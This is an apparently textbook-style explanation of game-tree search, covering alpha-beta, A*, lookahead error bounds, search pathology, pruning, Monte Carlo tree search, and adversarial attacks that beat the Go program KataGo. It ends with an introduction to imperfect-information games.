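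The formula counts the endings in two proofs. To show that a position is worth at least v, the program needs one good move at each of Anna's turns and every reply by Boris, which makes b^⌊d/2⌋ endings. To show that it is worth at most v, the program needs one good reply at each of Boris's turns and every move by Anna, which makes b^⌈d/2⌉ endings. The two proofs share one ending. *Research Re* (2024) explains alpha-beta through these two proofs, which together form the *minimal tree*. In the counting game, Anna could prove that she can get at least 4 points with 9 of the 81 endings. She would need 17 in total to also prove that no opening gives her more.

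With 30 moves at each turn and a depth of six plies, alpha-beta evaluates at least 53,999 positions at the end of the lookahead, compared with 729 million for plain minimax. If the moves come in random order, it evaluates a few million. In the worst order, it evaluates as many as minimax.

Chess programs have to guess the best move order, because a program that knew it in advance would have no need to search. They try captures and checks early, along with moves that caused a cut-off in a similar position. The reply that causes a cut-off doesn't have to be the best one, so it also helps to start with a forcing reply that leaves few continuations to search.

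*Iterative deepening* uses the search itself to order the moves. The program searches one ply, then starts again and searches two, then three, each time beginning with the moves that looked best in the previous search. In the ideal case with 30 moves, the five shallower searches examine 30,716 endings, which adds 57% to the number examined in the six-ply search. The total of 84,715 is still far below the few million that a random order requires. The program also has a move ready whenever its time runs out, but this doesn't settle how long it should keep deepening.

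### A single agent looking for the cheapest route

An agent without an opponent can't rely on replies to cut off a line, but it can prune with an estimate of the cost still to come. The standard method is A* ("A-star"). For every unfinished route, it adds the cost so far to the estimated remaining cost, and it always extends the route with the lowest sum. Suppose a truck can take the coast road or the hill road:

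| Road | Cost to the junction | Estimated remaining cost | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | €20 | €50 | €80 |
| Hill | €50 | €40 | €40 |

The sums are €70 for the coast and €90 for the hill, so A* extends the coast road first and finds a complete route for €100. The hill road might cost only €90, so A* extends it too and finds a complete route for that amount. No unfinished route has a sum below €90, so the search ends.

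This result is optimal because the estimates never exceed the true cost. Every unfinished route will cost at least its sum, so once a finished route costs no more than any of those sums, no other route can be cheaper. If the estimate for the hill had been €60, that road's sum would have been €110, and A* would have stopped with the €100 route.

A planner can get an estimate that is never too high by dropping a rule from the problem and computing the best route without it. Dropping a rule can only add routes, so the best one can't get worse. Ignoring the bridge's 12,000 kg limit is therefore safe in the estimate, even though the planner in the last section went wrong by ignoring it when discarding states. However, a less accurate estimate makes the search slower.

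*Weighted A** multiplies the estimate by a number w greater than 1, so the search heads more directly for the goal. With w = 2, the sums are €120 for the coast and €130 for the hill. The program extends the coast road, finds the €100 route and stops, because €100 is less than €130. It extends one road instead of two but pays €10 more than necessary.

The path that weighted A* returns costs at most w times the optimum. Until the search ends, some unfinished route lies along the cheapest path. Let g be its cost so far, e the estimate of its remaining cost and C the cost of the cheapest path. Its weighted sum is g + we, which is at most w(g + e) and therefore at most wC. The program stops only at a finished route that costs no more than the weighted sum of any unfinished route, so the finished route also costs at most wC. In the example, the limit is €180 and the returned path costs €100. The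 same argument applies when the estimate is too high by accident. If the estimate is always at most 1.5 times the true cost, ordinary A* returns a path that costs at most 1.5 times the optimum.

These guarantees hold only if the search finishes. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* gives the example of units in real-time strategy games, which may have to move before a complete search can finish. Such an agent looks a few steps ahead, evaluates the states it can reach, takes one step and plans again.

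### What stopping early costs

How much reward this agent can lose depends on how far it looks ahead, how accurate its evaluation is and how heavily it discounts the future. Let h be the number of steps it looks ahead, and let γ be the *discount*, a number below 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one today. Suppose the agent has a correct model, replans after every step and evaluates every state to within ε of its true value.

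The errors start at the edge of the search. Each step back towards the present multiplies an error by γ, and choosing the highest value doesn't enlarge it. By the time the agent compares its first actions, it has taken h steps back, so its value for each action is off by at most γʰε. As in the last section, choosing by such estimates costs at most twice the error, here 2γʰε. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every later step too, so the total loss is at most

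2γʰε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γʰε / (1 − γ).

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states the case h = 1 as a lemma. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound falls as the agent looks further ahead, while the work grows much faster:

| Steps of lookahead | Most the agent can lose | Action sequences to examine, with 3 actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 243 |
| 20 | 2.4 | about 3.5 billion |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no strategy can earn more than 10 in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. Bounds of 18 and 11.8 exceed this maximum, so they rule nothing out. The bound first becomes informative at seven steps, where it is 9.6.

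An agent can actually lose this much. Suppose it looks 20 steps ahead, overrates a state at that depth, and gives up 0.24 to step towards it. The next day it can see one step further, where that path looks poor, but it can give up another 0.24 to step towards a new overrated state. If it does this every day, its losses add up to 2.4, although it could have stayed on the first path without losing anything.

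*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a bound that divides by 1 − γʰ instead of 1 − γ. With a correct model and a perfect search, this bound is only 0.28 at 20 steps. It applies to an agent that carries out its whole 20-step plan before planning again, because that agent can make the mistake only once every 20 steps. An agent that replans daily usually gains from new information, but its worst case is larger.

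The same bound has a term for errors in the model, and longer lookahead doesn't remove it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.01. The bound is then about 2.1 for 20 steps of lookahead and 1.8 for 50, where nearly all of it comes from model error.

Chess has no natural discount, and the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Searching deeper then doesn't shrink the largest possible error, so the bound gives a chess player no reason to do it.

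### Trouble just beyond the last ply

Large evaluation errors often arise because the search stops in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last ply of a search is a queen taking a defended pawn. The evaluation function counts a gain of 1, but the opponent takes the queen on the next ply, for a net loss of 8. This is an example of the *horizon effect*, in which a program misjudges a position because the decisive event lies just beyond its search depth.

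A program can also make its position worse by delaying a loss past its search depth. Suppose it searches exactly four plies ahead and is bound to lose a bishop within that range. Giving up a pawn would force the opponent to respond, which would delay the loss of the bishop by two plies. The search then counts a loss of 1 instead of 3, so the program gives up the pawn. It later loses the bishop anyway and is down 4. A maintenance planner that counts costs over the next twelve months can make the same mistake by postponing every repair until month thirteen.

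*Quiescence search* deals with the first case. At its depth limit, the program keeps searching captures and recaptures until the position is quiet, then evaluates it. Some programs also search checks and other forcing moves more deeply, which can help with the second case. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), both methods take a lot of experimentation because their effect depends on the program's evaluation function. Both can still fail, since a quiet move can also prepare a threat beyond the horizon.

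### When deeper search chooses worse

Deeper search usually improves play in chess and similar games, and *Research Re* cites several studies that found a strong correlation between search depth and playing strength. But in some games, a program that looks further ahead chooses worse moves. Researchers call this *pathology*.

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that searching deeper can lead to worse choices in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The game starts with a square board randomly filled with ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left. If that square holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the ones still on the board, which becomes a much better guide as the board shrinks. Nau calculated how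 often a search of each depth picks the winning half when only one half wins. With up to seven moves left, deeper search tended to help. As the number of moves left rose above seven, deeper search more often made the correct choice less likely, unless the search came close to the end of the game.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Each player has two moves, and every position is won or lost independently of its neighbours. The proportion of positions lost for the player to move is 38.2%, the value that stays the same from one ply to the next. The evaluation function misjudges 10% of won positions and 10% of lost ones. If Anna is lost, both her moves lead to positions that are won for Boris, and the program recognises her loss only if it judges both correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so searching one ply raises the program's error on lost positions from 10%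 to 19%. Its error on won positions falls to 7%, but its overall error rises to 12%. After two plies the overall error is 14%, and after four it is 19%.

Minimax treats each estimate as true, and nothing here corrects the errors. In most real games, neighbouring positions have similar values. For example, a chess player with an extra rook usually still has it two plies later. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews artificial games in which each ending is worth the sum of the values along the path to it. In those games, the similarity between neighbouring positions is enough to prevent pathology in minimax.

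Pathology also depends on where in the tree a program can recognise a win. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one program with two evaluation functions. When the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, deeper search made the program's decisions worse. This pathology disappeared with the function that recognised wins at various levels.

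In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues combined simulations with tests on two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order. All three games contained situations where deeper search led to worse choices, an effect called pathology. In chess, the effect was limited to certain parts of the game. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology is worst when there are many moves at each turn, neighbouring positions have dissimilar values, and the evaluation function can return only a few distinct values.

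*Thinking Too Much* reports that pathology is a practical problem in route-finding and reviews conflicting evidence on its cause. In one set of small artificial trees, estimates that never exceeded the true cost prevented pathology, provided they were also consistent from one step to the next. In the 8-puzzle, estimates that were too high prevented it. Both results are compatible with the lookahead bound, because an agent's actual loss can rise with depth even as its maximum possible loss falls. Nguyen and Ramanujan show that sampling-based search can also become pathological.

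A program's output doesn't show whether searching deeper makes its choices worse, a problem called pathology, because a search of any depth simply returns a choice. A designer can check for pathology by solving small versions of the problem completely and counting how often searches of each depth choose correctly.

### Cutting branches without proof

*Forward pruning* skips branches that probably won't change the result, while alpha-beta skips only those that can't. A program that considers 10 moves at each turn instead of 30 can search almost nine plies with the same effort that used to reach six. But it may discard the best move, and this risk grows with depth. If it keeps the right move 98% of the time at each ply, it keeps every right move along an eight-ply line only 85% of the time.

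Pruning a good move does much more harm in some positions than in others. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish to classify moves in large samples of positions. In about 40–50% of the positions, over 90% of the alternatives to a good move changed which side stood better. Later in the game, most positions were either ones where almost any move kept the advantage or ones where almost every wrong move lost it. A rule that discards most moves does little harm in the first kind of position but can lose the game in the second.

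Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs used chess knowledge to select a few plausible moves and ignored the rest. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) recount in *Verified Null-Move Pruning* that these programs often lost to programs that searched every move, once those could look five plies ahead. Forward pruning returned in the early 1990s with a method that uses a short search to decide what to cut.

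This method, *null-move pruning*, assumes that making the best move is always better than passing. The program skips the player's turn, which chess rules forbid, and then searches to a reduced depth. If the player's score still reaches beta, a real move should do at least as well, so the program cuts the branch. With eight plies left and a reduction of three, it searches four plies after the pass. The program doesn't try this when the player is in check, and it never allows two passes in a row.

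In some positions, which chess players call *zugzwang*, every legal move makes things worse. Suppose Anna and Boris each have only a king and a pawn, the pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. Whoever has to move loses, because their king must step away and give up the pawn. If it is Anna's turn but the program lets her pass, Boris has to step away instead, so the program mistakes her lost position for a win and cuts the branch. Such positions are rare in the middle of a chess game but common in endings with few pieces, where programs usually switch null-move pruning off. *Learning to Play* notes that zugzwang matters more in Othello, so Othello programs either don't use null moves or use them differently.

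The shallow search after a pass can also miss a threat beyond its reduced depth. Reducing the depth further saves more time but causes the search to miss more threats.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu add a *verification search*. When the pass suggests a cut, the program first reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches the real moves, with ordinary null-move pruning below them. If a real move also reaches beta, the program makes the cut. If none does, passing was better than moving, so the program treats the position as zugzwang, restores the full depth and searches again. In the pawn ending, it would find that each of Anna's moves loses the pawn.

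They compared the methods in their own chess engine. The first two result columns cover 138 tactical positions searched to ten plies:

| Method | Positions examined | Correct solutions, of 138 | Mates in four found, of 434 | Mates in five found, of 353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null move, reduction of 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 433 | 347 |
| Null move, reduction of 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 | 385 | 292 |
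| Null move, reduction of 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 | 379 | 286 |
| Verified, reduction of 3 | 1.4 billion | 71 | 431 | 340 |

The verified version found nearly as much as the most cautious one with about an eighth of the work. With 60 minutes per game, it also scored 68.5 out of 100 against the version with a reduction of 2. The gain comes mainly from finding threats that the shallow search had missed, not from pawn endings like Anna's, because the test sets left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns. On a set of 999 positions searched to eight plies, however, the verified version examined more positions than the version with a reduction of 2. Verification also doesn't prove that a cut is safe, because the checking search is itself shallower and contains unverified cuts. The authors claim only that it detects most zugzwangs.

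*Late-move reduction* relies on the move order. The program searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, then repeats a search at full depth if a reduced move turns out better than expected. Suppose it searches 4 of 30 moves fully and the other 26 two plies less deeply, which takes a thirtieth of the work for each. If a full search of one move is one unit of work, the total falls from 30 units to about 4.9, plus any repeat searches. The program can still miss a sacrifice whose benefit appears only beyond the reduced depth, because the move looks bad in the reduced search and is never searched again.

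*Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) lists two more methods, futility pruning and multi-cut pruning. Futility pruning skips a quiet move near the depth limit if the player is so far behind that no quiet move is likely to make up the difference. Multi-cut pruning drops a position once shallow searches of several moves all suggest a cut-off. Both use thresholds that a programmer has to tune.

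A program can also limit its search to moves that serve the players' known goals. A bridge program, for example, can consider a few familiar card-playing schemes instead of every legal card. If the goals reduce 30 moves to 5 at each turn, the program has 15,625 six-ply sequences to search instead of 729 million. But it will never consider a move that serves only a goal missing from its list.

The effect of pruning depends on whose moves the program leaves out. If Anna ignores some of her own moves but examines all of Boris's replies through to the end of the game, she may miss a better plan, but she can still count on the payoff she finds. If she ignores one of his replies, she can no longer count on it. In the tree with moves A, B and C, suppose she overlooks Boris's second reply to C and the unknown third reply gives her at least 8. She then values C at 8 and plays it, and Boris chooses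 the overlooked reply, which gives her 4 when A would have secured 5. When a mistake would be serious, a program that prunes the opponent's moves should search every reply to its chosen move before playing it. In this example, that check would lead Anna to play A instead.

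## Searching by sampling possible continuations

Alpha-beta search has to examine every reply that could change its answer, which takes a lot of computation when there are many moves. The first player in Go can choose from 361 points, so there are about 130,000 possible sequences for the first two moves. *Monte Carlo tree search* examines a sample of continuations instead. It tries moves repeatedly, averages the results, and runs more trials of the moves that have done well so far.

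Each trial, or simulation, has three steps. In the *selection* step, the program starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree it has built until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. In the *evaluation* step, it estimates the value of that position by playing random moves to the end of the game (a *playout*), applying a hand-written evaluation function, or running a neural network. In the *update* step, it adds the position to the tree and includes the estimate in the average for every position along the path.

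The most widely used selection rule is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. At each of Anna's turns, it selects the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c √(ln N / n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result so far from playing a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, N is the number of visits to the current position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has tried only a few times. An untried move has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every move once before it repeats any. On Boris's turns, the program subtracts the bonus and selects the move with the lowest score.

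Suppose Anna can play A or B, and each result is her chance of winning. A quick evaluation gives 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Boris has two replies to each move. His replies to A are worth 0.9 and 0.1 to Anna, and his replies to B are worth 0.5 and 0.4. Since he will choose the lower number, A is really worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.4. With c = 1, the search runs like this:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Line tried | Result | Average for A | Average for B |
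|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 0.6 | 0.60 | – |
| 2 | – | – | B | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.33 | A, first reply | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.55 | B, first reply | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.33 | A, second reply | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.40 | B, second reply | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 1.31 | 1.24 | A, second reply | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In the third simulation, both moves have the same bonus, √(ln 2) = 0.83, so the search selects A for its higher average. In the fourth, B has the larger bonus because it has fewer trials. In the seventh, the search returns to Boris's second reply to A, which is the worse one for Anna. A's average then drops below B's, so a program that plays the move with the highest average would correctly choose B. A program that plays the most visited move would need two more simulations to choose B.

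The average for A is still far above its true value of 0.1, because it includes the first estimate and a reply that Boris would never choose. It approaches 0.1 only as his better reply takes up a growing share of the visits.

### A learned prior can hide a move

Trying every move once is wasteful when most moves are clearly bad. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, directs its search with a neural network. For every position, the network outputs an estimated result and a *prior*, which is a probability for each move. Training adjusts the prior to match the moves that the search favoured, and the estimate to match the results of finished games. The search then selects the move with the highest

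Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where P(a) is the prior of a. The bonus is now finite for an untried move, and it shrinks in proportion to the prior.

Suppose the network gives one move a prior of 0.999 and a sacrifice a prior of 0.001. With c = 1.5 and 800 visits, the bonus for the untried sacrifice is 1.5 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.04. The favourite's own bonus is still 0.05, so the search won't have tried the sacrifice even once if it assigns both moves the same value. If the sacrifice starts with a lower value, the wait is much longer:

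| Starting value of the sacrifice | Visits before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| Same as the favourite | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 lower | about 6,300 |
| 0.3 lower | about 42,000 |

The search can still try the sacrifice, but with 800 visits the effect is the same as forward pruning. KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses a similar rule. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo also starts an untried move's estimated value below the average for its position, and that the gap widens as the moves already tried account for more of the prior probability.

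Low priors cause the search to skip more moves deeper in the tree, where it visits each position fewer times. A search that visits a position 50 times will usually skip a reply with a prior of 0.01. If that reply is Boris's, Anna is no longer guaranteed the payoff that the search estimates.

### What is proved about UCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT identifies the best action as the number of simulations approaches infinity. This works because ln N keeps growing, so a neglected move eventually has the largest bonus and the search returns to it. The proof doesn't establish how many simulations a given problem needs, and Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a simple problem that needs an enormous number.

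In a version with 20 decisions, the agent can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 20 times earns 1. Until a simulation reaches the end, continuing always looks worse than stopping, because every later stop gives a smaller reward. The search therefore continues only when the exploration bonus makes up a difference of at least 0.05.

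With c = √2, a position on the path can therefore have n visits only if the position before it has at least e^(n/800). By the time UCT first reaches the payoff of 1, the position six steps along the path must have at least 8,192 visits. The position before it must then have at least 28,000, the one before that about 1.6 × 10¹⁵, and the one before that, still three steps from the start, a number with over 800 billion digits. Trying every sequence of 20 choices would take only about a million simulations.

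*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an error in the original proof and extended the result to the AlphaZero rule. For the same 20 decisions, with equal priors and c = 4, its formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷. The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, apparently from using natural logarithms where the formula has base-2 logarithms. The proofs assume a search that keeps returning to endings it has already seen. A program that never revisited an ending, or whose prior strongly favoured going on, would solve this example quickly.

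Coquelin and Munos also give a safer version of UCT, with much larger bonuses near the start of the tree, and prove a limit on its total regret over all simulations. For 20 decisions, however, that limit is uninformative until the agent has run about 10¹⁸ simulations. Another of their methods cuts branches early with high confidence, but the agent must know how much payoffs can vary within a branch. Plain UCT is therefore a heuristic with no guarantee for the number of simulations that a bounded agent can run.

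### Traps that an average conceals

UCT can also misjudge short, ordinary-looking positions. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and one of Anna's moves loses to one of Boris's ten replies and wins against the other nine. Random playouts give this move an average value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If Boris needs two exact replies in a row to refute another move, each one in ten, a random playout contains the refutation with probability 1/100, and the average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Both moves lose against good play, but the one that is harder to refute gets the higher value.

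Suppose Anna also has a safe move worth 0.7. The search will prefer the safe move only when more than 15% of the simulations through the losing move end in the refutation. If the refutation requires one exact reply, that share starts at 10% and rises quickly, because UCT tries all ten replies and then mostly repeats the one that won for Boris.

If the refutation takes two exact replies, the share starts at 1%. In random playouts, Anna's average result is 0.8 after Boris's correct first reply and 1 after each of the other nine, so the search needs many visits to tell them apart. It must then find the second exact reply after each move Anna could make in between. A low prior on either reply would delay this further. A four-ply minimax search would be certain to find the refutation if its evaluation function scored the final position as lost.

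Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied such positions in chess and called them *shallow traps*, because the opponent can force a win within a few moves. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, they argued that UCT tends to misjudge these traps. Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson found a similar weakness in artificial games. Steven James and colleagues concluded that the usefulness of random playouts depends on how smoothly payoffs vary across a game. Payoffs vary abruptly at a trap, where a single reply turns a win into a loss.

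### When more simulations make the choice worse

More simulations usually help UCT recognize a trap, but they can also make its choices worse, just as deeper search can in minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for this pathology in an artificial game in which every position is a win for one of the players. If the player to move is losing, every move leads to another lost position. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, which they call the *critical rate*. At γ = 0 no move is a mistake, and at γ = 1 every winning position has only one correct move. The unforgiving chess positions from the last section have a critical rate above 0.9.

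Suppose γ = 1, each player has two moves at every turn, and Anna has one winning move and one losing move. The table shows what share of the positions that can follow each of them are wins for her:

| Plies after Anna's move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After her winning move | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 38% | 69% | 34% |
| After her losing move | 0% | 50% | 25% | 63% | 31% | 66% | 33% |

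The difference between the two moves' average results halves with every ply. A search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results therefore becomes worse at telling the two moves apart as the tree grows, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Minimax with perfect evaluations would still distinguish them, because it does not average over moves that a good player would avoid.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT behaves this way at γ = 1 if its exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of simulations. For 1,000 simulations, c must be at least about 8,500, whereas the formula that Coquelin and Munos analyse has c = √2, or about 1.4. A value of 8,500 is impractical because the exploration bonus becomes so large that the search chooses moves without regard to their results.

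Their experiments matter more, because pathology appeared at far lower constants. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, most of them 50 plies deep, and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations. To imitate a realistic evaluation function, they drew the estimates for won and lost positions from the scores the chess engine Stockfish gives such positions.

At γ = 1, more simulations led UCT to choose worse moves for every exploration constant, number of moves per turn and evaluation method tested. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per turn and a large exploration constant. At γ = 0.5, it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search was more vulnerable than UCT, and searching more worsened its choices even at γ = 0.5.

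These games are harsher than chess in at least two ways. The critical rate stays the same throughout, while in chess it varies widely from position to position. The model also draws the estimate for each position separately, so a position and its successor can get very different scores even when both are won, which is less common in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT is pathological in real games. They advise plotting the quality of UCT's choices against the number of simulations before using it.

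### A Go program that beats professionals and loses to a novice

KataGo generally plays better with more search. Its designers measured its strength mainly in games against itself and other strong players, but those games gave little information about its worst case. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's 2022 network, using 4,096 simulations (called visits) per move, is much stronger than the best human players. They then trained a program specifically to beat it.

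The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. During its search, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way the attacker did.

The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing was safe. They then repeated the training, which produced the *cyclic attack*.

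In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo enclose it in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The attack won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Without further training, it also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and beat a strong KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the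 start.

An opponent trained in this way provides a lower bound on exploitability. Since the attacker wins 97% of games, KataGo would win at most 3% against a best response. KataGo's results against professionals did not reveal this weakness.

### Three defences and the attacks that survived them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo could learn to resist adversarial attacks. KataGo's developer had already introduced one defence. From December 2022, he started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Later networks stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

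Another attacker exploited a different weakness in the same network. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training games, and against the resulting May 2024 network the two attacks won 3% and 0% of games at the same numbers of visits as before. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which forms a larger ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

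The researchers also tried nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo's network played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved network. The final network could usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the attacker from the last round, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

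A separate attacker, trained only against the final network, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train that network. The defence also weakened ordinary play. The original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against the new program at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that only plays against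 itself may rarely meet the positions that would expose its mistake.

Defending against known attacks took much less computation than finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the defences took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while finding new attacks took 5,114. However, the defences didn't carry over to small variations. People see most of these attacks as one trick with one answer, capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring itself, but the trained networks kept failing when the inner group had a new shape or size.

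### What more search repaired

More search weakened every attack, but by very different amounts:

| Network under attack | Attack | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
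| After nine rounds | Last-round attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

When KataGo searched eight times as much, the separately trained attack almost stopped working. The two-stone trick also became less effective as KataGo searched more. But the original cyclic attack still won most games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

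Wang and colleagues tested which mistakes more search could correct. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to a less trained version of the cyclic attacker, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

They then took five positions from games in which the fully trained attacker had beaten KataGo at 1 million visits. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The samples are small because an expert selected and judged the positions by hand, but the difference between them is large.

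The fully trained attacker seems to set traps that take longer to close. In 25 games against KataGo with less search, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to save it, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits. This resembles the trap with two exact replies. The network's estimates still favour KataGo until a simulation reaches the capture, so their average changes only after many simulations have gone that far.

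Some of the attackers in the table beat KataGo even when it used far more search than it had during their training. The one that forms a larger ring never faced more than 1,024 visits in training, yet it won most of its games at 65,536. A designer therefore can't make such a program safe just by giving it more search than an attacker has the compute to train against.

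## Searching when some information is hidden

Alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search both start from a position that the players can see. In poker, auctions and negotiations, an agent doesn't know exactly which position it is in. Its *information set* contains every course of play that the agent can't tell apart from the real one, so the agent has to follow the same strategy in all of them. In two-player Texas hold'em, for example, a player who has just received two cards could be facing any of 1,225 opposing hands.

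*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a coin game. Boris secretly sets a coin to Heads or Tails, and Anna guesses which. He pays her 1 for a correct Heads, 2 for a correct Tails, and nothing for a wrong guess. If Anna guesses Heads with probability p, she gets p on average when the coin shows Heads and 2(1 − p) when it shows Tails. These are equal at p = 2/3, which guarantees her an average of 2/3. If Boris also chooses Heads two-thirds of the time, both of her guesses earn 2/3 on average, so she can't do better. These two strategies form the only equilibrium, and the game is worth 2/3 to Anna.

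Suppose Anna waits until her turn and searches from there for the best guess. The search needs a probability for the coin, so she assumes that Boris chose Heads with his equilibrium probability of 2/3. Every guess then earns 2/3, and the search may return "always Tails". If Boris knows this, he always chooses Heads and Anna earns nothing. Her exploitability has risen from 0 to 2/3, although she had the right rules and equilibrium. A small error in the assumed probability can make "always Tails" look strictly better. If she assumes that Boris chooses Heads 65% of the time, Tails earns 0.70 and Heads only 0.65.

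In chess, the best move from a position doesn't depend on what either player might have done earlier. Here, Anna guesses Heads two-thirds of the time so that Boris has no reason to favour either side of the coin, and he chooses a side before her search begins. A search that holds his earlier strategy fixed can't account for how his choice might change in response to her strategy. Researchers call such a search *unsafe*. It often works well in practice, but Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that it can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games.

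### Solving a smaller game first

Anna could avoid the problem by solving the whole game in advance, but this is infeasible for large games. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) reports that a linear program can solve two-player zero-sum games with fewer than about 10⁸ positions. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed, has more than 10¹⁴ decision points. Strong poker programs therefore compute a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, and refine it during play. The blueprint usually comes from an *abstraction*, a smaller game that resembles the real one.

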